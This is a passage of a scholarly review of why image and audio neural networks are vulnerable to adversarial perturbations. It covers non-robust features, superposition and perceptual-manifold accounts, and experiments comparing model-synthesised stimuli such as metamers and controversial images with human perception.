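The same researchers also tried to remove the quirks with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. At an ε of 1, the share of successful attacks scoring below 0.1 fell from 64.3 to 27.8 per cent. But at an ε of 3, the network's accuracy rose only from 3.7 to 7.5 per cent. An attacker still needed to change pixels by only about 3 levels on average to alter its useful features, compared with 13 levels for an adversarially trained network. Most of the vulnerability therefore remained, as Ilyas and colleagues had predicted.

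### When training favours non-robust features

A network could in principle fit its training images with robust features alone. Li and Li (2024) proved in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* that, under certain assumptions, ordinary training does not produce such a network. They studied simplified images made of patches. Each class has one robust and one non-robust feature, and every patch contains one of the two plus random noise.

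The proof depends on two assumptions about the data. First, the robust feature, such as a cat's ears, is much stronger than the non-robust feature wherever it appears, while the non-robust feature is about as faint as the noise. Second, the non-robust feature appears in so many more patches that it has the larger total when the strength in each patch is raised to a power of at least 3 and the results are added up.

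In Li and Li's simulation, one patch has the robust feature at strength 2 and fifteen have the non-robust feature at strength 1. Using the third power, the totals are

robust: 1 × 2³ = 8

non-robust: 15 × 1³ = 15

Early in training, each feature's weight grows at a rate that depends on these totals. Growth also speeds up as a weight gets larger, so the non-robust feature's lead widens. Soon the network classifies nearly every training image correctly, the loss is close to 0, and almost no gradient remains for learning the robust feature. The trained network classifies nearly all clean images correctly but misclassifies nearly all attacked ones.

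Adversarial training begins the same way. But once the network relies on the non-robust feature, the attacker can cancel that feature in every patch, so its weight stops growing. The robust feature is too strong to cancel, and its weight keeps growing until it dominates.

The conclusion depends heavily on the second assumption. If the robust patch had a strength of 3, its total would be 27 and the same reasoning would favour the robust feature. Li and Li report that ordinary networks mainly learned non-robust features on three real image collections, including CIFAR-10. But they measured this with image sets each built to contain only one kind of feature, and the work on robustified images suggests that such sets do not separate the two kinds cleanly. The proof also covers only two-layer networks and attacks that take a single gradient step.

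Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, whose first author also led the patch proof, made a different assumption about the data and reached a different explanation. They studied images that fall into several well-separated clusters, with more than one cluster per class. Each cluster's centre is a robust feature, and a network that detected every cluster separately would be robust. They proved that ordinary training instead produces units that respond to an average of the centres. With 100 clusters, such a network withstands perturbations only about a tenth as large as the best network could. Training the network to name the cluster, rather than just the class, removes the weakness. In this setting, the weakness comes from how training combines robust features, so it is closer to a flaw in the model than to a property of the images.

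### Which claims have held up

It is now well established that networks learn useful non-robust features and that these are enough for some generalisation. In the 2026 replication on CIFAR-10, networks trained on relabelled images scored 62 per cent with random labels and 33.4 per cent with the fixed rule. Neither Nakkiran nor Wallace disputes that ordinary perturbations can carry information about classes. Li, Wang and colleagues dispute only whether that information should be called real.

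It is less certain whether non-robust features explain most attacks. The answer changes with the size of the perturbation and the method of attack, and the only direct measurement relies on transfer between similar networks as proof of a feature. Other explanations may also account for the same attacks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose that attacks may work mainly because networks store more features than they have dimensions.

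Researchers also disagree about whether the features are meaningless to people. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) argues that perturbations contain features people can identify, and that networks trained on relabelled images learn from these. This could be consistent with the fixed-rule result, because a pattern may be recognisable once someone isolates it and still be faint enough for a small perturbation to reverse.

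The claim that networks rely mainly on non-robust features has the weakest support. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a robust one on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. Both networks classified 66.1 per cent correctly, while only the ordinary network was right on another 10 per cent and only the robust network on another 4.3 per cent. The robust network was therefore right on about 87 per cent of the photographs that the ordinary network classified correctly. With stronger adversarial training, this fell to 78 per cent. As on CIFAR-10, most correct answers did not require the features that adversarial training removes, though the ordinary network may have used them anyway.

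Zhang and colleagues argue that non-robust features actively misled the ordinary network on the 4.3 per cent. When they filtered out fine detail, the network got 31.8 per cent of these photographs right. But they had selected photographs that the network got wrong, so its accuracy could only go up, which weakens this evidence. Trimming 2 per cent from the edges moved 738 of the 2,140 photographs out of this group and 873 others into it, which suggests that many were borderline.

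Results on medical images are similar. Across five collections, Mouton and colleagues found that discouraging non-robust features lowered accuracy on clean images by 2 to 12 per cent, but networks trained only on non-robust features did even worse. To test directly how much a network relies on non-robust features, researchers could remove them from ordinary photographs and count how many of its answers changed. But work on robustified images suggests that robust features are themselves made of non-robust ones, and if so, nobody can yet run that test cleanly.

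## Explanations from the geometry of representations

The non-robust-features hypothesis traces adversarial perturbations to patterns in the data. Two more recent accounts place the cause in the network. One is that networks are easy to fool because they store many features in too few dimensions. Toy models strongly support this, but results from image classifiers are mixed. The other is that a network accepts far too wide a range of images as examples of each class. This account compares networks with people, but nobody has measured the range that human observers accept.

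### How small pushes add up

A layer of a network turns each image into a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many researchers think that networks represent a feature, such as fur or a wheel, as a direction in this space. A layer with 20 dimensions has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. It can hold more features if their directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. Reading out one feature then picks up a little of the others:

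reading of feature j = aⱼ + sum over other features i of (aᵢ × overlap of i and j)

Here aᵢ is how strongly the image activates feature i. The overlap runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 for directions at right angles. The extra terms do little harm on ordinary images, because most features are absent from any one image and the network can learn to ignore weak readings.

An attacker can change the reading of one feature by shifting many others slightly at once. Suppose a layer stores 100 features of equal length in 20 dimensions, so that the typical overlap between them is at least 0.2. The attacker shifts every feature except the target by 0.05, up or down depending on the sign of its overlap with the target. At an overlap of 0.2, each shift changes the target's reading by only 0.01, but the 99 shifts together change it by 0.99, almost as much as if the target feature were fully present. If the shifts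 were up or down at random, they would typically change it by about 0.1. The whole perturbation has a 2-norm of 0.5, and a perturbation of that size to the target feature alone would change its reading by only 0.5.

Gorton and Lewis argue that perturbations look like noise because the attack changes many features that have nothing in common except their overlap with the target, so the mixture means nothing to a person.

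### Evidence from toy models

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on a toy network that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022. The network compresses 100 input values, each standing for one feature, into 20 numbers and is trained to reconstruct all 100. It stores more features when they appear rarely, so the experimenter can control superposition by changing how often features appear.

The team trained 30 of these networks, varying how often each feature appeared, from every input to a tenth of them. They then attacked the networks by changing each input by up to 10 per cent of its length. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, though vulnerability dipped where the features were arranged in opposite pairs.

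Changing how often features appear also changes the data, which could affect vulnerability in other ways. Gorton and Lewis therefore ran the reverse experiment, keeping the data the same and using adversarial training to make the networks robust. The robust networks stored fewer features per dimension. In one pair they examined closely, the average overlap was twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one. Robust networks also resisted attacks better than expected from their level of superposition, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number.

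Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a toy classifier in which the correct answer is always known. Each class has its own group of inputs, and the correct class is the one whose inputs have the largest total. The experimenter can therefore check whether a perturbation has fooled the network or has really changed the class. For this network, the perturbation that does most to favour a wrong class k over the correct class j follows a simple formula:

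change to input i ∝ vᵢ · (wₖ − wⱼ)

Here vᵢ is the direction in which input i moves the network's internal response, and wₖ and wⱼ are the directions the network uses as evidence for the two classes. Perturbations found by an ordinary gradient attack matched this formula with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score 0. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

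The same experiments suggest why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs varied independently, networks trained from different starting weights arranged their features differently, and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred. The networks arranged their features almost identically when the inputs for neighbouring classes tended to appear together, and 98 per cent of attacks transferred. Ilyas and colleagues had explained transfer by the features that networks share, but in these experiments attacks transferred reliably only when the networks also arranged those features similarly.

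### Do image classifiers behave the same way?

Nobody knows how to set the amount of superposition in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis could only test whether making a network robust reduces it. They compared ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training of increasing strength. Since they could not count the stored features directly, they used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rebuild a layer's responses from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. More superposition should leave a larger reconstruction error.

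The error was lower for more robust networks, as the hypothesis predicts. In the last stage of the network, a many-step attack also raised the average number of active dictionary features from 126 to 351. Gorton and Lewis could think of no other reason for the lower error, but a robust network's responses may vary along fewer dimensions. That would make them easier for almost any method to rebuild, whether or not the features overlap less.

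A different measure gave a more complicated answer. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, calculated each dictionary feature's share p of the total activity and converted the shares into an effective number of features:

effective features = exp(−Σ p log p)

This number is high when many features are equally active and low when a few dominate. Adversarial training did not always lower it, so robustness does not always require less superposition. On tasks with ten classes, the number often fell, by up to 60 per cent, but on tasks with two classes it rose to as much as double. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep ones. The rise in the deep layers disappeared when the team made the network a quarter as wide.

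Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks with spare capacity become robust by adding features, while networks short of capacity drop some. That might reconcile their result with Gorton and Lewis's, because ImageNet is a much harder task than CIFAR-10 for a network of similar size. But both studies depend on sparse autoencoders, and Bereska and colleagues warn that different autoencoder settings can give different feature counts for the same network.

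Stevinson and colleagues avoided autoencoders by studying the final layer of vision transformers. They inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores, which forced the directions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes to overlap. An attack that turns a truck into a car also raises or lowers the scores of the other eight classes, and the overlaps predict by how much. The table compares these predictions with real attacks at ε = 2.

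| Dimensions for ten classes | Correlation of predicted and actual side effects | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Overlap largely determined the form of the attack in the narrowest layers. The same effect appeared without a narrow layer when the team penalized large weights more strongly, which made the network's responses vary along fewer dimensions.

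But widening the layer from two dimensions to ten raised accuracy under attack by only 2.3 points, even though the directions for the ten classes no longer need to overlap. Stevinson and colleagues take the table as evidence that the vulnerability does not come only from a lack of capacity. The small gain also suggests that overlap in the final layer is not the main reason these classifiers are vulnerable. Overlap in earlier layers might be, but this experiment did not measure it. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, and accept that networks can be vulnerable without it.

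### Superposition and non-robust features together

Gorton and Lewis did not establish why adversarial training should reduce superposition. Elimadi (2026) proposes in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, the useful but fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described, so fewer features have to share the same dimensions. If so, the two hypotheses complement each other, because the fragile features come from the data and superposition determines how they interfere inside the network.

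Elimadi used the same toy network with 100 features and 20 dimensions, but made 30 features strong by multiplying their values by 6 and the other 70 weak by multiplying theirs by 0.2. The weak features stood for non-robust ones. At each of four levels of sparsity, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features. At two of those levels, a network with ordinary training dropped none.

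The result is clear partly because of how Elimadi built the data. The attack could change an input by roughly 1 (a tenth of the average input length), while no weak feature could exceed 0.2. An attacker could usually erase all the weak features in an input at once, and a network gains little by storing features that an attacker can always erase. The network also had to reconstruct its input rather than predict classes, so the weak features were not "useful" in Ilyas and colleagues' sense. Bereska and colleagues found extra features in the deep layers of a robust ResNet-18, which suggests that real networks do more than drop features.

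### The range of images a network accepts

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) starts from the images a network assigns to a class rather than the features it represents internally. It defines the network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible images that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9. The manifold for "cat" therefore includes every image the network confidently labels a cat, even if it doesn't look like one to a person.

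To sample from this set, they start with an image of pure random noise and follow the gradient that raises the probability of "cat", stopping as soon as it passes 0.9. After repeating this many times, they measure how many directions the resulting images vary in, using the participation ratio:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance of the images along one of a set of perpendicular directions. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, so images that vary equally in every direction have a ratio of 3,072. Images that vary in only two directions, with variances of 9 and 1, have a ratio of 100/82, or about 1.2, because 90% of the variance lies along one of them.

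The table compares networks' manifolds with ordinary photographs of the same classes.

| Network | Numbers per image | Ratio for the network's manifold | Ratio for photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | about 10 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |
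| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |

Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues call the gap "exponential misalignment". They argue that this gap explains adversarial examples, because a manifold that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every image. In a simplified model where the manifold is an ellipsoid, the squared distance from a random image to the manifold falls from about 500 to about 50 as the dimension rises from very low to 3,072. For comparison, a perturbation with an ε of 8 has a squared length of at most about 3.

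They tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, whose accuracy under attack ranged from zero to over 70 per cent. More robust networks had manifolds with lower participation ratios that were farther from random noise. The researchers plot these trends but give no correlation coefficient. One fairly robust network, which kept 43 per cent accuracy under attack, still had high ratios, between 1,397 and 3,016 depending on the class. The researchers judged the samples by eye and found that they looked like real objects only for a few classes in the most robust networks, such as a deer from a manifold with a ratio of 80.

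CLIP learns to match images with captions and gives no class probabilities by itself, so the team used a threshold of 0.6 on its image-caption similarity score. Photographs typically score only about 0.3 with a caption such as "an image of a cat", so they fall outside the set. A caption of random letters gave a manifold of about the same dimension as meaningful captions did. These results show that following a gradient can raise CLIP's score far above its normal level in almost any direction, but they don't measure how wide a range of images CLIP would ordinarily match with "cat".

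The 0.9 threshold causes a similar problem for robust networks, whose confidence in photographs they classify correctly is typically only 0.6 to 0.7. Many ordinary photographs therefore fall outside their manifolds. Because the threshold is stricter for less confident networks, it may account for part of the trend across the 18 networks.

### What starting from noise does to the result

Random noise varies equally in every direction, so its participation ratio is 3,072. A slight change to the noise is enough to make a standard network label it a cat, so the samples keep nearly all of the noise's variation. A robust network requires larger changes, which can move the samples further from the noise and lower the ratio. The dimension and distance results are therefore not independent tests, because both depend on how much the image has to change.

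If the search started from photographs instead of noise, a standard network's samples would be photographs with faint perturbations. Their participation ratio would probably be close to that of photographs, in the tens rather than the thousands. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the search from photographs for the "truck" class, but they reported only distances, which were slightly shorter than when the search started from noise.

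An earlier method depends less on the starting point. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) started with a photograph from another class and allowed it to change only within a random slice of image space. They measured how many dimensions the slice needed for a gradient search to reach the target class with 50 per cent probability. The fewer dimensions the slice needs, the more dimensions the class must have. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, every class had more than 3,000 dimensions. Starting from other kinds of image made no difference, so starting from noise does not fully explain why standard networks accept such an enormous range of images.

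However, Fort and colleagues found the opposite trend for robustness. Networks with higher-dimensional classes were more robust to random noise, blur and other common defects. They measured dimension differently and did not test adversarial robustness, so their result does not contradict the 2026 trend, but it does mean that high dimension is not in itself a sign of poor perception.

### The missing measurement of people

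The human figure of about 10 comes from photographs in standard collections, and Salvatore and colleagues did not ask anyone which images looked like cats. People also recognise cats in sketches, cartoons and noisy pictures, which these collections leave out. The human figure therefore covers a narrower range of images than the model figure, which includes every image the network would accept.

Noise spreads its variance thinly over all 3,072 directions, so it raises the numerator of the participation ratio much faster than the denominator. By a rough calculation, adding noise with the same total variance as the photographs would raise their ratio from 10 to about 40. Noise with four times the variance would raise it to about 230, close to the figure for the most robust networks. A photograph that fills a quarter of the frame, with coloured static around it, contains about that much noise,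 and people could probably still recognise a cat in it if the picture were large enough.

The gap between people and the most robust networks may therefore be much smaller than the difference between 10 and 250. The gap between people and standard networks is more certain, because a ratio of 3,060 would require noise with about 280 times the variance of the photographs, and nobody could see a cat through that much noise.

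Fort and colleagues' method would give human categories a much higher dimension. A random d-dimensional slice through a plain grey image contains a noisy copy of any picture. If we ignore the limits on pixel values, the variance of the noise is about (3,072/d − 1) times that of the picture, so the two variances are equal when d is 1,536. If people can recognise a cat through that much noise, their "cat" category has at least 1,536 dimensions by this method. That is fewer than the 3,000 or more of a standard network, but about 150 times the figure of 10.

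A psychophysical experiment could replace these guesses with a measurement. The experimenter would draw noisy copies of photographs from random slices of different sizes and show the same images to people and networks. People would choose from the network's list of classes plus "none of these", because otherwise they would have to name an object even when shown pure static. Plotting the proportion of correct answers against slice size would give a psychometric function for people and one for each network, and the threshold of each function would give a dimension.

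This would still underestimate the human dimension, because the slice might contain an image that people recognise more easily than the noisy copy. The experimenter could search each slice for such images using the gradients of robust networks, which Gaziv and colleagues used to change what people see, and have people judge the results. Observers should also judge images produced by Salvatore and colleagues' method, mixed with noisy photographs. If people name the intended class for many of the robust networks' samples, those networks are closer to human perception than their dimensions suggest.

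## Testing people on stimuli built from a model's own responses

Salvatore and colleagues did not show their samples to people, but other researchers have built images and sounds from a model's responses and tested people on them. Models usually match human perception less closely in these experiments than in tests on natural stimuli. People often cannot recognize images that an ordinary network treats as equivalent to a photograph. Adversarial training reduces this mismatch but does not remove it.

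### Why natural images separate models poorly

Two classifiers that each label 99 per cent of test photographs correctly can disagree on at most 2 per cent of them. If an experimenter shows people 1,000 of the photographs, at most 20 can reveal which classifier answers more like a person.

Even then, the more accurate classifier isn't necessarily the more humanlike one. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, give the example of telling pets from wild animals in photographs. Owners tend to photograph pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. A network that picks up traces the camera leaves in the image could beat one that relies on the animal's appearance, although people don't use such traces.

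Models of the brain have the same problem. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) reports that networks can accurately predict neurons' responses to natural images and still differ greatly in how well they generate images that control those neurons.

An experimenter can compute stimuli that expose a difference between model and human perception, rather than search for photographs that do. Which of several methods to use depends on whether the aim is to test one model against people or to choose between rival models.

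### Model metamers

In colour vision, metamers are lights that contain different wavelengths but look identical because the eye responds to them in the same way. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, applied the idea to networks. They recorded a layer's responses to a photograph, then started from an image of random noise and adjusted its pixels over 24,000 steps to reduce

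mismatch = ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

A is the list of the layer's responses to the photograph, and A′ is the list of its responses to the changing image. Because information in these networks travels only forwards, an image that matches the photograph at one layer also matches it at every later layer, including the one that outputs the label. The responses at earlier layers can differ, so the two images may look nothing alike.

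The network's responses to a metamer never exactly match its responses to the photograph. Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if the two sets of responses were far closer, on three separate measures, than responses to randomly paired images, and if the network gave both images the same label.

Feather and colleagues then asked people to name the object in the metamer. If people recognise objects using the same information as the layer, they should recognise the metamer as easily as the photograph. If they can't, the network ignores differences that people need to recognise the object. The test did not require the two images to look identical, because a person may notice a change of colour or position that doesn't change what the object is.

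A model can pass this test without being a good model of human vision. A network that copied its input would pass, because its only metamer for any photograph would be the photograph itself.

### Recognition by layer

The main vision experiments used ten networks with ordinary training, five of them trained on especially large image collections. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask, and chose one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right 6.25 per cent of the time. They recognised close to 90 per cent of the natural photographs. Metamers from early layers looked much like the photographs and were easy to recognise, but recognition fell with each later layer and was near chance by the final layer. Many of the late metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers followed no reliable pattern.

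Three of the first five networks ranked first, second and fourth at the time on a benchmark for predicting activity in the visual cortex. Predicting brain responses to natural images well did not guarantee that a network's metamers would be recognisable.

Feather and colleagues found the same result for hearing, using metamers of two-second speech clips built from two networks trained to identify spoken words. Listeners typed the word they heard in the middle of each clip, choosing from 793 words, so guessing would succeed about once in 800 trials. Listeners' recognition again fell sharply for metamers from late layers, which sounded like noise.

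Two other types of training also failed to make late metamers recognisable to people. Four of the vision networks tested were self-supervised, meaning they had learned without labels, and two were trained on images with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape.

People recognised metamers from all five adversarially trained vision networks more easily than those from ordinary networks. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect. Even so, people recognised metamers from the late layers of the adversarially trained networks less often than natural photographs. The scores probably understate the remaining gap, because people can often pick the right answer from 16 options even when the image is badly distorted.

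For the hearing networks, perturbing the sound wave during training helped in most cases, but perturbing a cochleagram, which represents a sound roughly as the inner ear does, helped more.

Across 26 vision networks, robustness and metamer recognisability correlated at 0.73, mostly because adversarially trained networks scored higher on both. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31, which could be due to chance. These results therefore don't show that robustness itself makes metamers recognisable.

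A comparison of two modified AlexNets supports the same conclusion. One filtered out fine detail before each step that shrinks the image, to prevent false patterns. The other began with fixed filters and added noise to imitate the primary visual cortex. The two were about equally robust, but people recognised the first network's metamers much more often, mainly those from its middle layers.

### Are the failures due to quirks or to the search?

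A metamer that people can't recognise might reflect a peculiarity of one network instead of a general difference between networks and people. Feather and colleagues found strong evidence of such peculiarities, since other networks also failed to recognise most metamers made from the late layers of an ordinary ResNet50. Across 219 layers of various vision networks, people tended to recognise the same metamers that other networks recognised.

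People may have quirks of their own, but nobody can measure a person's neural responses in enough detail to build metamers from them. *MAME* describes an alternative that uses feedback from human observers to explore metamers. Feather and colleagues argue that recognition does not have to involve such quirks, since adversarial training and better filtering both reduced them.

If quirks cause the problem, an image that matches several networks at once should be easier to recognise. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) adjusted each image for a few steps on one network, then on the next, cycling repeatedly through the group. Late metamers from a group of four convolutional networks were recognisable, and those from robust convolutional networks were clearer still. A group of ordinary transformers (networks based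 on self-attention) produced images that were neither recognisable nor natural-looking.

This supports the idea that convolutional networks have individual quirks, but the evidence has gaps. Lukas and colleagues used other networks to measure recognition and automated measures to rate appearance, and ran no new tests on people. Their "late" layers were 80 per cent of the way through each network, while Feather and colleagues also tested the very last ones. Matching four networks also constrains an image more than matching one, which would tend to bring it closer to the original photograph regardless of what the networks had in common.

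A classifier's quirks matter even if other classifiers don't share them, because someone who relies on that classifier alone is exposed to everything it ignores.

Networks of similar design can also share some peculiarities. *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* (Ono, Yamashita and colleagues, 2026) used 80 networks from 15 design families to predict activity in two areas of the human visual cortex. The study built each metamer to match the predictions of a whole family, then tested it on the other families. The average error was 0.087 within the family and 0.413 in other families, on a scale where 1 is the typical difference between two unrelated photographs.

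Low error within a family was expected, because the metamers were built to achieve it. The results across families are more informative. Some pairs of families shared metamers better than others, and this pattern was almost the same whichever target photographs Ono and colleagues used (reliability 0.977). They did not test whether people could recognise the images.

The search method could also explain why people recognise the metamers poorly. Feather and colleagues tried several versions of it, but recognition stayed poor, and the metamers that best matched the model's responses were no easier to recognise. Favouring smooth images in the search made metamers from an ordinary AlexNet easier to recognise, but not as easy as those from an adversarially trained one.

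A metamer that has passed the checks is valid even if the search that found it was flawed, because the network responds to it almost as it does to the photograph. But the metamers a search finds may not be typical. The search starts from noise, so it tends to find noisy images if any produce a matching response. A search that started from the photograph would stop at once, because the photograph already matches. The near-chance scores therefore show that unrecognisable metamers exist and are easy to find, but not that most of a network's metamers are unrecognisable.

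*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) uses a very different search method, without gradients. It looks for images that one stage of the network represents as differently as possible from a reference picture, while one output unit, such as the unit for "cup", responds almost as it did to the reference. An evolutionary algorithm varies the 4,096 numbers that control an image generator and keeps the images that best meet both goals.

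Twenty-five people sorted the generated images into 12 categories. They recognised images from a robust ResNet50 more often than images from an ordinary one. This held at every stage where the method had maximised the difference. The metamer experiments found the same advantage for robust networks, so gradient-based search is unlikely to explain it.

The two methods give different results for depth, however. When the difference was in deeper layers, the robust network's images became harder to recognise and the ordinary network's became easier, which narrowed the gap between the two networks.

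The results disagree partly because the methods hold different things fixed. A metamer has to match every response in a layer, while Tausani and colleagues preserved only one output and made everything else as different as they could. Their generator had also learned from natural images, so its pictures lacked the fine noise usually seen in images synthesised from ordinary networks. That should have made them easier to recognise, but people still struggled with many of the images from the ordinary network.

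### Controversial stimuli

Metamers test one model at a time. To compare two models directly, Golan and colleagues synthesised controversial stimuli, which are images that the models classify differently. If model A classifies an image as a 3 and model B classifies it as a 7, a person's answer can match at most one of them.

Suppose the search is for an image that A will call a 3 and B will call a 7. Its score is the smallest of four numbers:

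score = min{ P_A(3), 1 − P_A(7), P_B(7), 1 − P_B(3) }

P_A(3) is the probability that model A gives to a 3 being present, and the other terms are defined the same way. If A gives 0.9 to a 3 and 0.1 to a 7, while B gives 0.8 to a 7 and 0.3 to a 3, the four numbers are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so the score is the lowest, 0.7. The search starts from noise and changes the pixels to raise the score. Golan and colleagues required a score of at least 0.75.

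People then rated how likely each digit or object was to be present. They could give high ratings to several categories or to none, which matters because many of the images show nothing recognisable. Golan and colleagues scored each model by the average correlation between its probabilities and each person's ratings. They estimated the human ceiling by correlating each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's.

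| | Handwritten digits | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Models compared | 9 | 7 |
| Controversial images | 720 | 420 in each of two batches |
| Ordinary test images | 100 | 60 |
| People | 30 | 60 |
| Closest to people overall | Analysis by Synthesis | Joint Energy Model |
| Closest on ordinary images alone | Standard classifiers | VGG-16 |

The models included standard classifiers, adversarially trained classifiers and generative models, which learn what images in general, or images of each class, look like. The model that did best on digits, Analysis by Synthesis, uses a separate network for each digit to estimate how probable the image would be as an example of that digit. The Joint Energy Model is a hybrid that learns both to assign labels and to estimate how natural an image is.

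When two standard classifiers disagreed about a synthesised image, people usually saw no digit, so neither classifier matched human perception. When a standard classifier disagreed with Analysis by Synthesis, the image nearly always looked like the digit that Analysis by Synthesis reported. A standard classifier trained on extra images without digits still classified meaningless patterns as digits.

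No model reached the human ceiling in either experiment. Golan and colleagues say that even the Joint Energy Model was far from predicting people's answers accurately.

They suggest that human recognition may be partly generative. The results with digits support this better than the results with photographs. On controversial photographs alone, the Joint Energy Model did not differ significantly from the adversarially trained classifiers, and its overall lead came from ordinary images. It did beat a standard classifier of the same design. However, it also refined each image 20 times before answering, so its training may not account for the whole difference.

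The scores also depend on which models are compared. A model that is easy to fool scores poorly when paired with one that is hard to fool, because the simplest controversial image is then a recognisable 7 with a perturbation that makes the weaker model classify it as a 3. The ranking therefore partly reflects adversarial robustness. Reznik and colleagues later used the same principle to compare robust networks with one another, and none was clearly closer to human perception.

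### Eigen-distortions

A model can also predict how visible a small change to an image will be. *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (Berardino, Ballé and colleagues, 2017) computed the changes that a model predicts people will notice most and least easily, then measured human thresholds for detecting both.

The prediction comes from the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly a model's response changes when the image changes slightly in any direction. If the model's response to image x is f(x) plus random noise of equal strength in every direction, the matrix is

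J = (∂f/∂x)ᵀ (∂f/∂x)

Its eigenvectors are patterns of pixel changes, and each has an eigenvalue λ that measures the model's sensitivity to that pattern. The predicted threshold is proportional to 1/√λ. Suppose a model multiplies one pixel by 10 and leaves another unchanged. The eigenvalues are 100 and 1, so a person who perceived images as the model does would need a change ten times as large in the second pixel to notice it. The patterns with the largest and smallest eigenvalues are called the extreme eigen-distortions.

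On each trial, people saw a photograph and a distorted version of it for one second each, in random order, and said which looked more distorted. The threshold was the distortion strength at which they were right 75 per cent of the time. Each measurement took 120 trials, and the experiment used six photographs. A model did well if people had a much higher threshold for its "least noticeable" distortion than for its "most noticeable" one.

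In a test with ten people, the early layers of VGG16, a network trained to recognise objects, predicted human sensitivity better than its later layers. Moving to deeper layers made the patterns predicted to be most noticeable easier to see, as it should, but it generally did the same for the patterns predicted to be least noticeable.

The team also tested models that they had fitted to people's ratings of distorted images, this time with 19 observers. Three very different models predicted ratings held back from training almost equally well. The correlation was 0.86 for a four-layer convolutional network with 436,908 parameters, 0.84 for a reweighted VGG16, and 0.82 for a 12-parameter model of early visual processing.

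The 12-number model predicted thresholds for the eigen-distortions far better than the other two, which did somewhat worse than the early layers of the original VGG16. Even a simplified version of the 12-number model, with a correlation of only 0.74 on the ratings, beat the convolutional network. Berardino and colleagues conclude that building in known features of the visual system, such as adjusting to local brightness and contrast, helps a model generalise beyond the distortions in its training data.

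Two models can share the same extreme patterns and still differ elsewhere, so eigen-distortions can't always distinguish them. Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, therefore choose a pair of patterns whose predicted relative visibility varies most across a set of models. They applied this method to the 12-number model and its three simplified versions, and compared the results by eye. The full model and the simplest version seemed closest to human vision, although the simplest had done worst of the four in the 2017 experiment. A model's ranking can evidently depend on which distortions the experimenter picks, but judging by eye is less reliable than measuring thresholds.

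### Sounds that separate two models of the auditory cortex

Brain scans allow a similar comparison without asking listeners for judgments. Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2026), in *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy*, used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to compare an ordinary and a robust network as models of the human auditory cortex. The robust network predicted responses to specially synthesised sounds much better in every region they tested, an advantage that was completely hidden with natural sounds.

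An earlier version of the work, *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy* (2025), explains the method. The researchers first used each of two networks' responses to natural sounds to predict activity in voxels, small blocks of brain tissue. The two sets of predictions were so similar that testing with natural sounds could not have shown either network to be much more accurate than the other.

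They then synthesised sounds that brought the covariance between the two predictions close to zero in every voxel, while keeping the predicted responses strong enough to detect above the scanner's noise. When two sets of predictions are uncorrelated, the squares of their correlations with the true response can't add up to more than 1. If one model's correlation is 0.8, the other's can be at most 0.6. The synthesis treated both networks alike, so either could have turned out to predict the responses better.

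In six new listeners, the robust network predicted brain responses slightly better for these sounds than for natural ones, while the ordinary network's accuracy fell almost to zero. This version compared only one network of each kind, and it measured brain activity rather than what the listeners thought they heard.

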